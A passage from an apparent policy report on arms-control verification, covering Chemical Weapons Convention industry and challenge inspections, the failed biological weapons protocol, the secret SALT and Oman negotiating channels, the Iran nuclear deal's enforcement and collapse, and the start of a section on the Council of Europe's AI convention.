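| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

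Thiodiglycol, for example, is a Schedule 2 chemical used in some inks, and it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. An ink company that uses five tonnes a year must appear in its country's declaration but gets no routine inspections. If it uses twelve tonnes, inspectors may come. The rules for Schedule 3 and other chemicals apply only to producers, not to companies that buy and use them.

Even the choice between the words "plant" and "plant site" caused trouble, because a site may contain dozens of production units and companies did not want inspectors going through all of them. Countries therefore declare whole sites, while routine inspections focus on the relevant plant.

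By early 1989, the Conference on Disarmament had a working group on confidentiality. The final treaty has a separate annex on protecting information. Staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission can hear disputes about leaks. The NPT's safeguards had given nuclear companies similar protection.

Countries with large chemical industries also gained influence over the OPCW's Executive Council. Early in 1992, most delegations wanted a council of about 30 members, but satisfying everyone required adding seats.

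| Region | Seats | Of which normally for states with the most significant chemical industry |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The 16 industrial seats belong to governments, and the regional groups may weigh other factors when they fill them. Von Wagner supported the seats, arguing that inspections would burden countries with large chemical industries most and that the council could not work well without those countries. The IAEA's Board has similar seats for advanced nuclear states. The 16 seats fall short of a majority, though, and most important decisions need two-thirds of the council.

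The treaty set rules the companies could accept and gave the OPCW access to ordinary factories that no earlier arms control body had. By mid-1999, the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections, 120 of them at commercial plants.

### "Anytime, anywhere"

Routine inspections can only check what a country declares. Finding hidden weapons required a way to inspect undeclared sites. In April 1984, Vice-President Bush brought an American draft of the treaty to Geneva that would let any member demand to inspect a suspected site at short notice, and the country being inspected would have no right to refuse. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that critics thought this could make an agreement impossible.

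The offer was less generous than it looked because it covered only sites that a government owned or controlled. In a Soviet text on the Marxists Internet Archive, the Soviet government objected that this would open every Soviet factory to inspection but exempt most American ones, which were private. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once.

On 6 August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister reversed this position. He told the conference that his country accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal, and he invited delegates to a military site at Shikhany, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Another FAS article reported that the Soviet Union had agreed to all the main American terms on verification. The United States had proposed those terms expecting a refusal, and they now caused intense debate among American military and intelligence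 officials.

Something similar happened in the 1987 talks on intermediate-range missiles. In March, the United States proposed very intrusive verification, including short-notice inspections of suspected sites. After the Soviet Union showed that it was willing to accept them, American intelligence agencies and defence contractors began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see. By late August, the United States had dropped its demand for short-notice inspections. The treaty that December limited inspections to listed sites, with permanent monitors outside one factory in each country. Even so, it was the first disarmament agreement to include routine inspections, as Smithson points out.

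US officials may have meant the 1984 proposal partly as propaganda, or they may have wanted the inspections and only later recognized the drawbacks. Either way, they demanded inspections before they knew whether they could accept them at home. The difficulty was that inspections could expose secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, as one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument.

Britain tried to solve this problem by testing inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s. It found that hosts could cover equipment, remove papers and limit routes, yet still show inspectors that a building held no chemical weapons, an approach that became managed access. Negotiators had first thought of challenge inspection as a dramatic last resort for serious accusations. Its aims were still unsettled at the end of 1990, when *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), by a technical adviser to the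 British delegation, described the scope of such inspections as a particular difficulty.

The United States abandoned "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1991. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief by opponents of the treaty, says that this concession and Bush's promise not to use chemical weapons put the talks "on the fast track". But delegations still disagreed widely the following year. Some wanted to give the inspected country only a few hours to prepare, others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and someone suggested six months. One group wanted inspections to start automatically, and another wanted two-thirds of the council to approve each one. Some would have let the inspected country, in exceptional cases, offer only a flight over the site.

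### How a challenge inspection works

Article IX of the convention and a longer annex set out the compromise. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reproduces the article. The steps are as follows.

1. A member sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. It must explain its suspicion and give the information behind it, but it can hold back the exact location at first.
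2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Preparations continue in the meantime.
3. At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the Director-General tells the accused country which site they want to see.
4. Within 12 hours of their arrival at the point of entry, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site. It has 24 hours to accept the boundary that the accuser drew or propose a wider one.
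5. The host must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. The inspectors can then watch the exits, search departing vehicles under managed access, and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre strip outside.
6. If the two sides disagree about the boundary, they have another 72 hours to negotiate. After that, the host's version applies, though it must include everything inside the original one.
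7. The inspectors must get inside no later than 108 hours after they arrived in the country. They may stay for up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.
8. They submit a first report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a draft final report within 20 days of the inspection. The council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right.

The rule in the second step favours inspection, whereas the test ban treaty would require its council to approve each inspection.

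The greatest weakness is that a host can keep inspectors out of the site for five days, including the 12 hours' notice. That is long enough to remove documents and small amounts of material, especially as inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. It is probably too short to dismantle a large factory and clean every trace of nerve agent from the soil and drains.

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate access to each place. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists what the host may do to protect unrelated secrets. The host can cover equipment, log off computers or let the team choose only a sample of the buildings to inspect. It can also limit chemical tests to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In exchange, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it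 has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

This kind of rule depends on good faith, because the host decides what is sensitive. But the host's refusals are also evidence, since the final report, which goes to all members, must describe how much access and cooperation the inspectors got.

### An unused right

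The inspectors have practised this procedure, but Smithson described it as untested in 1999, and no later request is publicly known. Members have had occasions to use it, since the United States has accused several countries of violating the convention and Cuba has accused the United States. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites in April 2018.

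A government that requests a challenge inspection takes several risks. It must reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused country may later demand an inspection in return. If inspectors find nothing, a country that hid its weapons well can say it has been cleared. Other routes have often looked easier. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to investigate reported attacks in Syria. Its members voted in 2018 to let it identify those responsible, and they suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that from the absence of requests.

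American law may have made the inspections less credible. In October 1998, Congress passed legislation to carry out the treaty. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a provision that is still in the US Code, though the convention contains no such right. The US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. A third provision, according to Smithson, exempted many mixtures from declaration. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on a concentration threshold of 30%, but Congress set it at 80%.

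Smithson says the chemical companies did not ask for these exceptions, and the ban on exporting samples came from a condition that the Senate attached when it approved the treaty. Other parts of the law do protect businesses. Inspectors may not examine prices, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. An FBI agent accompanies most teams, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, presumably so that companies don't have to fear domestic penalties for what inspectors find.

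Smithson reports that two other countries told the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, that they would copy the US ban on sending samples abroad. Russia and South Korea also repeated American arguments for limiting tests on stored munitions. Negotiators in Geneva had spent years on the wording of managed access, but the US Congress, which had taken no part in the talks, then added a right to refuse inspections in one line of domestic law.

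### What the preparatory commission left open

The treaty opened for signature in Paris in January 1993. Von Wagner's last version, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), already included a plan for a preparatory commission and about 70 pages of material for it to work on.

The commission met in The Hague from February 1993 until the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. Its staff recruited and trained inspectors, prepared declaration forms and chose equipment. Delegates drew up financial rules and a detailed confidentiality policy. The first inspectors could therefore start work within weeks, in June 1997.

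The commission was less successful when a technical question affected costs or secrets. It worked largely by consensus, so governments could reopen arguments that the treaty's vague wording had left unresolved. It did not settle how dilute a mixture must be to be exempt from declaration, and members did not agree on a limit for the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals until 2009. Disagreements also remained about old weapons, the cost of inspections and the approval of some equipment.

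Von Wagner's text was based on the assumption that the United States and Russia, the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, might check each other's destruction work under their 1990 agreement, with the OPCW adding limited inspections of its own. But the agreement never entered into force, so the OPCW had to provide the inspectors itself.

Disputes over equipment continued after 1997. Many governments supported changes that limited what the inspectors' portable analysers could reveal. An analyser might report only whether a sample matched a chemical in its database. This protected trade secrets, but Smithson notes that the database was incomplete, so a real weapon could test negative. That made the ban on sending American samples abroad more harmful, because a full laboratory could have identified the substance.

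Members can change the treaty's lists of chemicals without every country having to ratify the change. They added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, after one was used in an attack in England the year before.

### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it with a secret weapons programme. The convention's members agreed in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Talks began in Geneva in January 1995, chaired by Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who had brokered the distribution of seats on the OPCW's council.

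Tóth followed much of the chemical weapons model. After delegations had spent years revising a shared draft, he presented his own text as chair in March 2001. Under it, countries would declare certain laboratories and production plants, a new organisation would visit some of them, and members could request an investigation of a suspected violation. On 25 July 2001, the American representative, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the text even with changes. Because the talks required consensus, they ended within weeks.

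Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection to concerns about proprietary information. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the large drug companies' trade association, had opposed routine visits throughout the talks. It accepted investigations where there was evidence of a violation, but wanted strong safeguards against unfounded accusations.

Drug companies had more to lose from an inspection than most chemical companies. An inspector can test for sarin without learning how a plant makes its legal products. In biotechnology, the valuable secret may be a living strain and the conditions in which it grows, so an inspector could take the secret by taking a swab. Drug companies also had less reason to want a treaty. Biological weapons were already illegal, and the protocol posed no threat to American companies' trade comparable to the one that helped persuade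 the chemical industry to support the chemical weapons treaty.

Mahley also gave military reasons. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to detect violations and would put national security and business information at risk. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a few cells and then clean its equipment, so inspections there are less reliable than in a chemical factory. Supporters replied that nobody expected a single visit to provide proof, and that declarations and visits together would make a large secret programme harder to run.

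The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to study the threat. Officials described the work as defensive, but they would have had difficulty explaining it to foreign inspectors. Political leadership also differed. The Clinton administration had supported a protocol in principle but had not settled the disagreements among its agencies, and the Bush administration, which rejected the text, distrusted treaties of this kind.

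There were other obstacles besides the United States. China, Iran and several other countries wanted Western governments to relax their export controls in return, and those governments refused. Some of the remaining states may have found it convenient to let the United States take the blame.

The drug industry alone therefore did not defeat the protocol. Tóth's text had already met many of its demands by limiting visits and giving hosts wide control over access. Those concessions made it easier for the American government to argue that the system would not catch cheaters. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the government was claiming that the protocol failed both requirements, revealing too much about innocent work and too little about weapons.

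Trial inspections and earlier cooperation with drug companies might have narrowed this gap. Several governments did hold trial visits, but American companies never made a public commitment like the one in Canberra. State interests differed more between the two negotiations. When the chemical talks ended, the United States and Russia both had stockpiles they intended to destroy, and American law required the Army to destroy its stockpile with or without a treaty. A ban with inspections would make other countries destroy theirs too. The biological protocol offered the United States no such exchange, since it had given up its biological weapons in 1969.

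## Secret channels: the 1972 missile agreements and the 2015 Iran deal

The United States and the Soviet Union settled much about chemical weapons in private, but other governments knew of their deals and could respond. The 1972 missile agreements and the 2015 Iran deal began with channels that almost nobody knew about. In 1971, the White House bargained with Moscow without telling its own chief negotiator. In 2012 and 2013, American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman while a larger group held the official talks. Each channel helped to end a deadlock. The channel with Moscow led to agreements with gaps in the text and a two-party commission that worked in private. The channel with Iran led to a deal with unusually strong enforcement rules, but the United States left the deal after less than three years.

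### A channel hidden from the delegation

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. The Soviet Union was rapidly building long-range missiles. The United States had stopped adding missiles but was fitting several warheads to many of its existing ones. The Soviets wanted to start with a treaty on missile defences alone, while the Americans wanted limits on offensive missiles at the same time.

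On 9 January 1971, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, took the problem to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Neither Smith nor the secretaries of state and defense knew that this channel existed. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses Nixon's secret tapes of his conversations to explain why he kept it from them. Nixon and Kissinger complained that leaks and stubborn officials were undermining their strategy. Nixon also wanted the credit for a breakthrough and worried that Smith or Secretary of State William Rogers would get it.

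His distrust predated the channel. Before the talks began, he had asked Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, to report to him directly. Nitze recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze* (1987) that he refused because a delegation could not work that way.

Kissinger's first offer was that the United States would accept a treaty on missile defences if the Soviet Union started no new land-based missiles until the two sides agreed on formal limits. Submarines might need "some special provision", but that could wait for detailed negotiations, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Two weeks later, Dobrynin asked whether the freeze would cover the quality of missiles as well as their number. Kissinger said it would cover only the number, because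 nobody could verify a freeze on quality.

Over the next four months, the two men repeatedly rewrote the description of the freeze. Kissinger summarised most of the drafts for Nixon in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

| Date in 1971 | Text | What the freeze would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Kissinger's oral offer | New land-based missiles, with submarines left for later |
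| February | American draft | Launchers for long-range land-based missiles |
| 12 March | Soviet draft | "Strategic offensive weapons", for discussion only after a treaty on defences |
| 15 March | Shorter American draft | All strategic missile launchers, including those on new Soviet submarines |
| 16 March | Joint draft | "Strategic offensive weapons", without a definition |
| 20 May | Public announcement | "Certain measures" to limit offensive strategic weapons |

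In early May, Semenov began describing something very close to Kissinger's proposal to Smith, first at a dinner and then during a five-hour conversation on a boat. Smith, who had no way of knowing about Kissinger's secret channel with Dobrynin, reported it to Washington as a new Soviet idea. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to ask what was going on. According to the transcript, which the State Department later published, Kissinger said he could not tell Smith that Semenov was misstating the Soviet position, because "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin replied that Semenov had no authority to make an offer, and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing about the channel either. Kissinger suspected Moscow of playing the two sets of talks against each other.

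Kissinger told Smith about the agreement over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Smith thought the result was good but the drafting was loose. He also objected that the text took a treaty on defences for granted, which would weaken his bargaining position. Kissinger said he had no room for further changes, and Smith replied that he could take no responsibility for the wording. According to Smith's record of the conversation, another document from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger defended the secrecy by saying that "the only way they could get the result was this highly secretive process".

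The two governments soon disagreed about what they had announced. Kissinger had wanted the Soviet letter to say that the limits on missiles and on defences would come "simultaneously". Dobrynin assured him that the letter already implied this, and Kissinger accepted. But when the official talks resumed, the Soviet delegation refused to discuss the missile freeze until it had finished the treaty on defences. The dispute resembled the one over private remarks about test-ban inspections in 1962, though this time the two sides had exchanged written texts.

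The secrecy continued after the breakthrough. In February 1972, before Dobrynin was due to see Secretary of State Rogers, Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed what Rogers did and did not know, according to the National Security Archive (2007).

### Submarines and heavy missiles

The Soviet delegation argued for months that submarine missiles did not belong in a first agreement. In 1972, a Soviet general told the Americans that a freeze on land-based missiles alone would be "sufficient", as Smith reported in a *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. Dobrynin complained that a freeze that included submarines would stop the Soviet programme while the United States prepared a new one.

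The drafts show that Kissinger added submarines on 15 March and then accepted vaguer wording a day later, which complicates his reputation for having overlooked them in the channel. He warned Nixon at the time that the phrase "strategic offensive weapons" still needed a definition, but he was mainly worried that Moscow would use it to include American bombers. Smith's delegation then had to negotiate about submarines without a clear Soviet commitment to include them.

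Kissinger went to Moscow secretly in April 1972 and obtained Soviet agreement to a ceiling of 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles. To reach that ceiling, the Soviet Union would have to scrap older missiles once it passed a starting figure. On 21 May, five days before the signing, Kissinger cabled Smith that the Soviet starting figure of 48 submarines was too high and that the real number was about 41 to 43. Because most of these submarines carried 16 missiles, starting at 48 instead of 42 would have let the Soviet Union add about 96 missiles without scrapping any. The final text set the starting figure at 740 missiles.

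Smith was still advising Kissinger on how to count older submarines. He ended one message by saying it was the best he could suggest in the short time available. The documents' editors at the State Department's Office of the Historian see miscommunication between the two men, "if not outright misunderstanding".

The other gap concerned heavy missiles. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, was about 32 metres long, compared with 18 metres for the newest American land-based missile. American officials feared that it could destroy their missiles in a surprise attack. The agreement therefore prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". The two sides agreed only not to enlarge their silos by more than 10 to 15%. The United States issued its own statement defining a heavy missile as any missile significantly larger than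 the biggest existing light one. The Soviet Union never accepted this definition, and within a few years it was putting a much larger missile, the SS-19, into silos built for light ones.

The back channel only partly explains this gap. Smith's delegation knew about the problem and pressed for a definition in Helsinki, but the Soviet delegation refused to give one. Better coordination might have made the Americans hold out longer, but the Soviet Union was developing new missiles, which gave it a strong reason to refuse.

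Nixon wanted an agreement before the November election, which made it harder to hold out for a better deal. He arrived at the Moscow summit with some of the terms still open. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, blames the time pressure for last-minute shortcuts. Kissinger kept the delegation in Helsinki until the end, and Nitze reached the signing ceremony after Nixon and Kissinger had left.

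In his memoir, *Doubletalk*, Smith complains of a "random process of high-level and somewhat erratic participation" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*). Raymond Garthoff, who served on the delegation, told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that the channel did find a new basis for agreement, but that the delegations could probably have done so too if they had been allowed to explore the same ideas. The change in the military balance may have mattered more than either channel. An interviewee told the broadcaster WGBH that such talks rarely succeed when one side is far ahead, and that by 1969 the Soviet Union was no longer far behind.

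Secrecy within the Soviet government made the delegations less useful. At one session, Semenov could not remember whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the bigger missile. General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him and later asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in such detail in front of Soviet civilians, according to The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*. But Dobrynin told Kissinger in May 1971 that the whole Soviet government had been working on each sentence of the announcement. Kissinger had no comparable help with his side of the text.

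Nixon signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences indefinitely, and the Interim Agreement froze offensive missiles for five years. The Senate approved the treaty that August. Congress also approved the freeze, but Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment directing future negotiators not to accept lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The administration's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) defended the freeze's unequal limits by pointing out that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The freeze therefore stopped only the Soviet Union from building more of them, and the United States could still add warheads.

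### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about compliance with both agreements. The commission had only two members, the United States and the Soviet Union. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to meetings in Geneva at least twice a year. Under rules from May 1973, the proceedings were private, and the commission could publish them only if both commissioners agreed.

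The commission had no inspectors. Each country monitored the other with its own satellites and radars, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide weapons from it. This was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense. Disputes ended without a majority vote, when the accused country changed what it was doing or the other country accepted its explanation.

The commission dealt with several questions in its first years.

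| Question | Who raised it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar new silos in Soviet missile fields | United States | The Soviet Union said they were launch control posts, and the United States eventually accepted this |
| A Soviet air-defence radar operating during missile tests | United States | The activity stopped soon afterwards |
| Shelters covering American missile silos during building work | Soviet Union | The United States eventually made them smaller |
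| Late dismantling of old Soviet launchers in 1976 | United States | The Soviet Union admitted the delay and held new submarines back from sea trials until it had finished |
| The large SS-19 missile | United States | No agreement, since Moscow had never accepted the American definition of "heavy" |

The commission worked best where a government could correct a practical problem without admitting wrongdoing in public. It could not settle the SS-19 dispute, because the negotiators had left the underlying question open in 1972.

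Privacy also made the commission easy to attack. In 1975, Melvin Laird, who had been Nixon's defense secretary during SALT, publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations. Most Americans could not tell whether the commission was resolving such complaints or suppressing them. The Carter administration published a summary of the cases in 1978, when it wanted support for another treaty. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accused the commission of covering up Soviet violations.

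By then the critics had a much stronger case, because in 1983 American satellites had found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In September 1989 it agreed to tear the radar down, and a month later its foreign minister publicly admitted that the radar broke the treaty. An open commission with the same two members might have embarrassed Moscow sooner, but it would have had no more power than the secret one to order the radar's removal.

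The commission also could not stop one member from reinterpreting the treaty. The Reagan administration decided on a reading that would have let it develop missile defences in space. Participants in the original talks sharply criticised it, and the Clinton administration later returned to the narrower reading, as the National Security Archive recounts.

### From Muscat to Geneva

Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme from the IAEA for many years. By 2012 it was negotiating with six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. They wanted to limit its enrichment of uranium, which makes reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for a bomb. The talks had made little progress.

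Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, offered to host American and Iranian officials privately. A first meeting in Muscat in July 2012 achieved little. In March 2013, Deputy Secretary of State William Burns led a second American team, which suggested that the United States might accept limited uranium enrichment in Iran. American officials had avoided saying this in the official talks. Iranians elected a more conciliatory president, Hassan Rouhani, that June, and by November the two sides had drafted much of an interim agreement.

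The effect of secrecy is hard to separate from these changes. The channel let American officials hint at a major concession without a public fight over it, as expected from Stasavage's argument. But the channel had existed for about a year before the Iranian election, and progress was much faster afterwards.

The United States told its partners about the channel in the autumn. In early November, ministers arrived in Geneva to discuss a draft that most of them had not helped to write. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected to how the draft treated Iran's stock of enriched uranium and a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. The ministers left without a deal, then agreed on a revised text on 24 November. Unlike Smith in 1971, France had the leverage to insist on changes, because Iran also wanted relief from European sanctions, which the United States could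 not lift.

The interim agreement lasted six months and could be renewed. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 5% during that time and to convert or dilute its more highly enriched stock. The text, in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, also set up a Joint Commission to work with the IAEA. The final agreement of July 2015 kept the commission and gave it a much larger role.

### Five votes out of eight

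The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action capped Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium and its enrichment level for 15 years, and its number of working centrifuges for ten. Iran would also apply an Additional Protocol. The IAEA would monitor uranium mines and mills for 25 years and centrifuge production for 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

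The six powers, the European Union and Iran each had one vote on the eight-member Joint Commission. Under EEAS's *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, it normally kept its work confidential and decided by consensus, so Iran could block most decisions. The negotiators made an exception to the consensus rule for access to undeclared sites.

If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at such a site, it would first ask Iran for an explanation. If it was not satisfied, it could request access, which started a countdown:

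1. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern.
2. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or with at least five votes.
3. Iran then had three days to comply.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes, enough to overrule Iran, Russia and China if those three tried to protect a site from inspection. This was a large improvement on the IAEA's ordinary special inspections, which need the state's agreement.

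Critics focused on the 24-day total. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can keep challenge inspectors out for only five days. Uranium leaves traces that are hard to remove in 24 days, but Iran might have had time to clean up smaller experiments without nuclear material, such as tests of explosives for a bomb. Owen Alterman, in an analysis for an Israeli research institute, also wrote that the arrangement barred inspectors from any site that Iran called military. Iranian leaders likewise claimed that military sites were off limits, but the agreement contained no such exemption. Its access procedure covered any undeclared site, though the agreement prohibited requests meant to interfere with Iran's military activities.

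The Western powers also designed the sanctions clause so that they would not need Russian or Chinese votes. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) suspended earlier UN sanctions and set out how they could return. A participant that alleged serious non-compliance first had to take its complaint to the Joint Commission, which normally had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, and an advisory board could give a non-binding opinion. If the complaint was still unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council.

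The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* the relief from sanctions. If it did not, the old sanctions came back automatically. The United States, Britain or France could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions, whereas a permanent member normally uses its veto to block them. Baruch had demanded in 1946 that the Soviet Union give up its veto on punishment, and his plan failed. The negotiators of 2015 left the veto in place but changed what the Council would vote on. Russia and China accepted this for sanctions on Iran, which was a far smaller concession than accepting it for sanctions on themselves.

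The clause dealt only with Iranian violations. Iran had no equivalent way to penalize the United States for leaving, though the text recorded Iran's position that it would stop carrying out its commitments if sanctions returned.

### The confidential arrangement with the IAEA

The IAEA also wanted to know about Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. On the day the main deal was concluded, it signed a "road map" with Iran for settling these questions by the end of 2015. Two further documents described how they would be settled, and one of these covered the military site at Parchin. The agency kept both documents confidential, as it usually does with the details of its arrangements with individual states.

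Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, learned of the documents on a visit to the IAEA in Vienna and called them secret side deals. A law passed that May required the president to send Congress every document related to the agreement. The administration said it did not have these two documents and offered classified briefings about them. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, met senators in August but would not hand over the documents.

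The Associated Press then published what it described as a draft of the Parchin arrangement. The draft suggested that Iranians would collect samples at the site, and in September they did so while the agency monitored them. Amano said this met the agency's standards. Opponents said the agency was letting a suspect gather the evidence.

In December, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with some work continuing until 2009. Its Board then closed the inquiry. The agency probably got more cooperation by keeping the arrangement confidential. But Congress had to judge the agreement without seeing the terms of one of the most sensitive inspections, even though inspection was the agreement's main selling point.

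### Withdrawal and the return of sanctions

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran exceeded those limits in stages from 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

The American withdrawal also left the Europeans with only four votes on the Joint Commission, so they would have needed Russia or China to win an access dispute. When Iran refused the IAEA access to two sites in 2020, the agency took the matter to its own Board instead and reached a settlement with Iran that August. The same month, the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, mostly because the United States had left the deal.

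Britain, France and Germany could still use the clause. They started the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired. On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called this invalid but could not stop it in the Council. The clause worked against Iran as its negotiators had intended ten years earlier.

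It did not bring inspectors back. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran had then cut off most access. TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reports that inspectors later returned to plants the attacks had not hit. Mehr News Agency reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, counted more than 12 inspections. A new war began on 28 February 2026. In September, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to let inspections resume until the American military threat ends.

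Before the June 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in bombs. It no longer knows how much of this uranium there is or where it is. It has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began. It stresses that a lack of verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted the material.

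In September 2026, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Russia or China can veto any new sanctions, because the Western powers have already used the clause in the 2015 deal that let them restore UN sanctions without facing a veto.

### What made the deal fragile

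Secrecy is the weakest explanation for the American withdrawal. The Oman talks became public in November 2013, and the other powers then had 20 months before the final deal to change what the Americans and Iranians had started. The confidential arrangement with the IAEA gave opponents a good argument, but most of them already opposed the agreement. The ABM Treaty also grew out of a secret channel, which was hidden from more of the American government than the Oman talks were, and it lasted 30 years.

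The lack of Senate approval mattered more. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment, which his successor could leave without breaking a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that this could happen. But Obama could not have got the deal ratified as a treaty. That would have required 67 votes in favour, and in September 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed. Ratification does not fully protect an agreement either. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice and without a Senate vote.

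Opposition to the terms explains both why the deal was never ratified and why the United States withdrew. Critics objected that the main limits would expire, that Iran could continue to enrich uranium and that the deal did not cover its missiles. Trump gave the same reasons when he withdrew in 2018. Israel, the deal's most determined opponent abroad, was not in the talks. If it had been, it might have demanded stricter terms. But it wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether, and the Oman channel had begun to make progress only after the United States dropped that demand.

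## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a drafting group closed to observers

Unlike the Oman talks, which excluded other governments, the talks on the first binding international treaty on AI included 57 states and the European Union (EU). They drafted the text without the companies, academics and campaigners who were following the process. The treaty is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024.

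The convention deals mainly with how governments use AI, for example to help decide who gets a benefit. It doesn't limit how capable AI systems may become, and nobody proposed sending inspectors to data centres, so the negotiation reveals little about verification. It does show how governments bargain over AI and what they will concede to keep the United States involved.

### Who had a vote

The Council of Europe started with a preparatory committee in 2019. Companies, academics and civil society groups could join its working groups. A consultation in 2021 found broad support for a binding treaty, but disagreement about whether to regulate companies directly and how strong enforcement should be. This account comes from Hoxtell (2025), *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on interviews about the talks.

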